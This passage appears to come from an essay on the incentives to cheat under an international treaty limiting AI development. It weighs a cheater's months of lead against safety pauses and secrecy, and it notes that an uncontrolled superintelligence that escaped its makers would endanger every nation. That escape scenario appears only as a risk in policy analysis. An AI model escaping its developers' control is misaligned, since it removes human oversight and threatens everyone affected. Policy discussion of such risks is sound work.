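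The cheat in the example is only 2.6 months ahead. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win the race, thinks a leader may need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or use much of its compute for safety research. A six-month pause would last more than twice as long as the cheat's lead. If the cheat moved a third of its research compute to safety, it would be back at the capped level and would stop gaining on its rival. Secrecy also makes safety work harder, because outside scientists can't look for mistakes in a project they don't know exists.

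A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat, since it would probably end up with a system it couldn't control. But the belief would deter cheating only as long as it lasted. Davidson expects political leaders and public opinion to change over the life of a treaty, and a leader who trusts the project's engineers may dismiss the danger as other people's propaganda. Rivals could take no comfort from the argument, because a superintelligence that escaped its makers would threaten them too, and they would have had no chance to inspect it.
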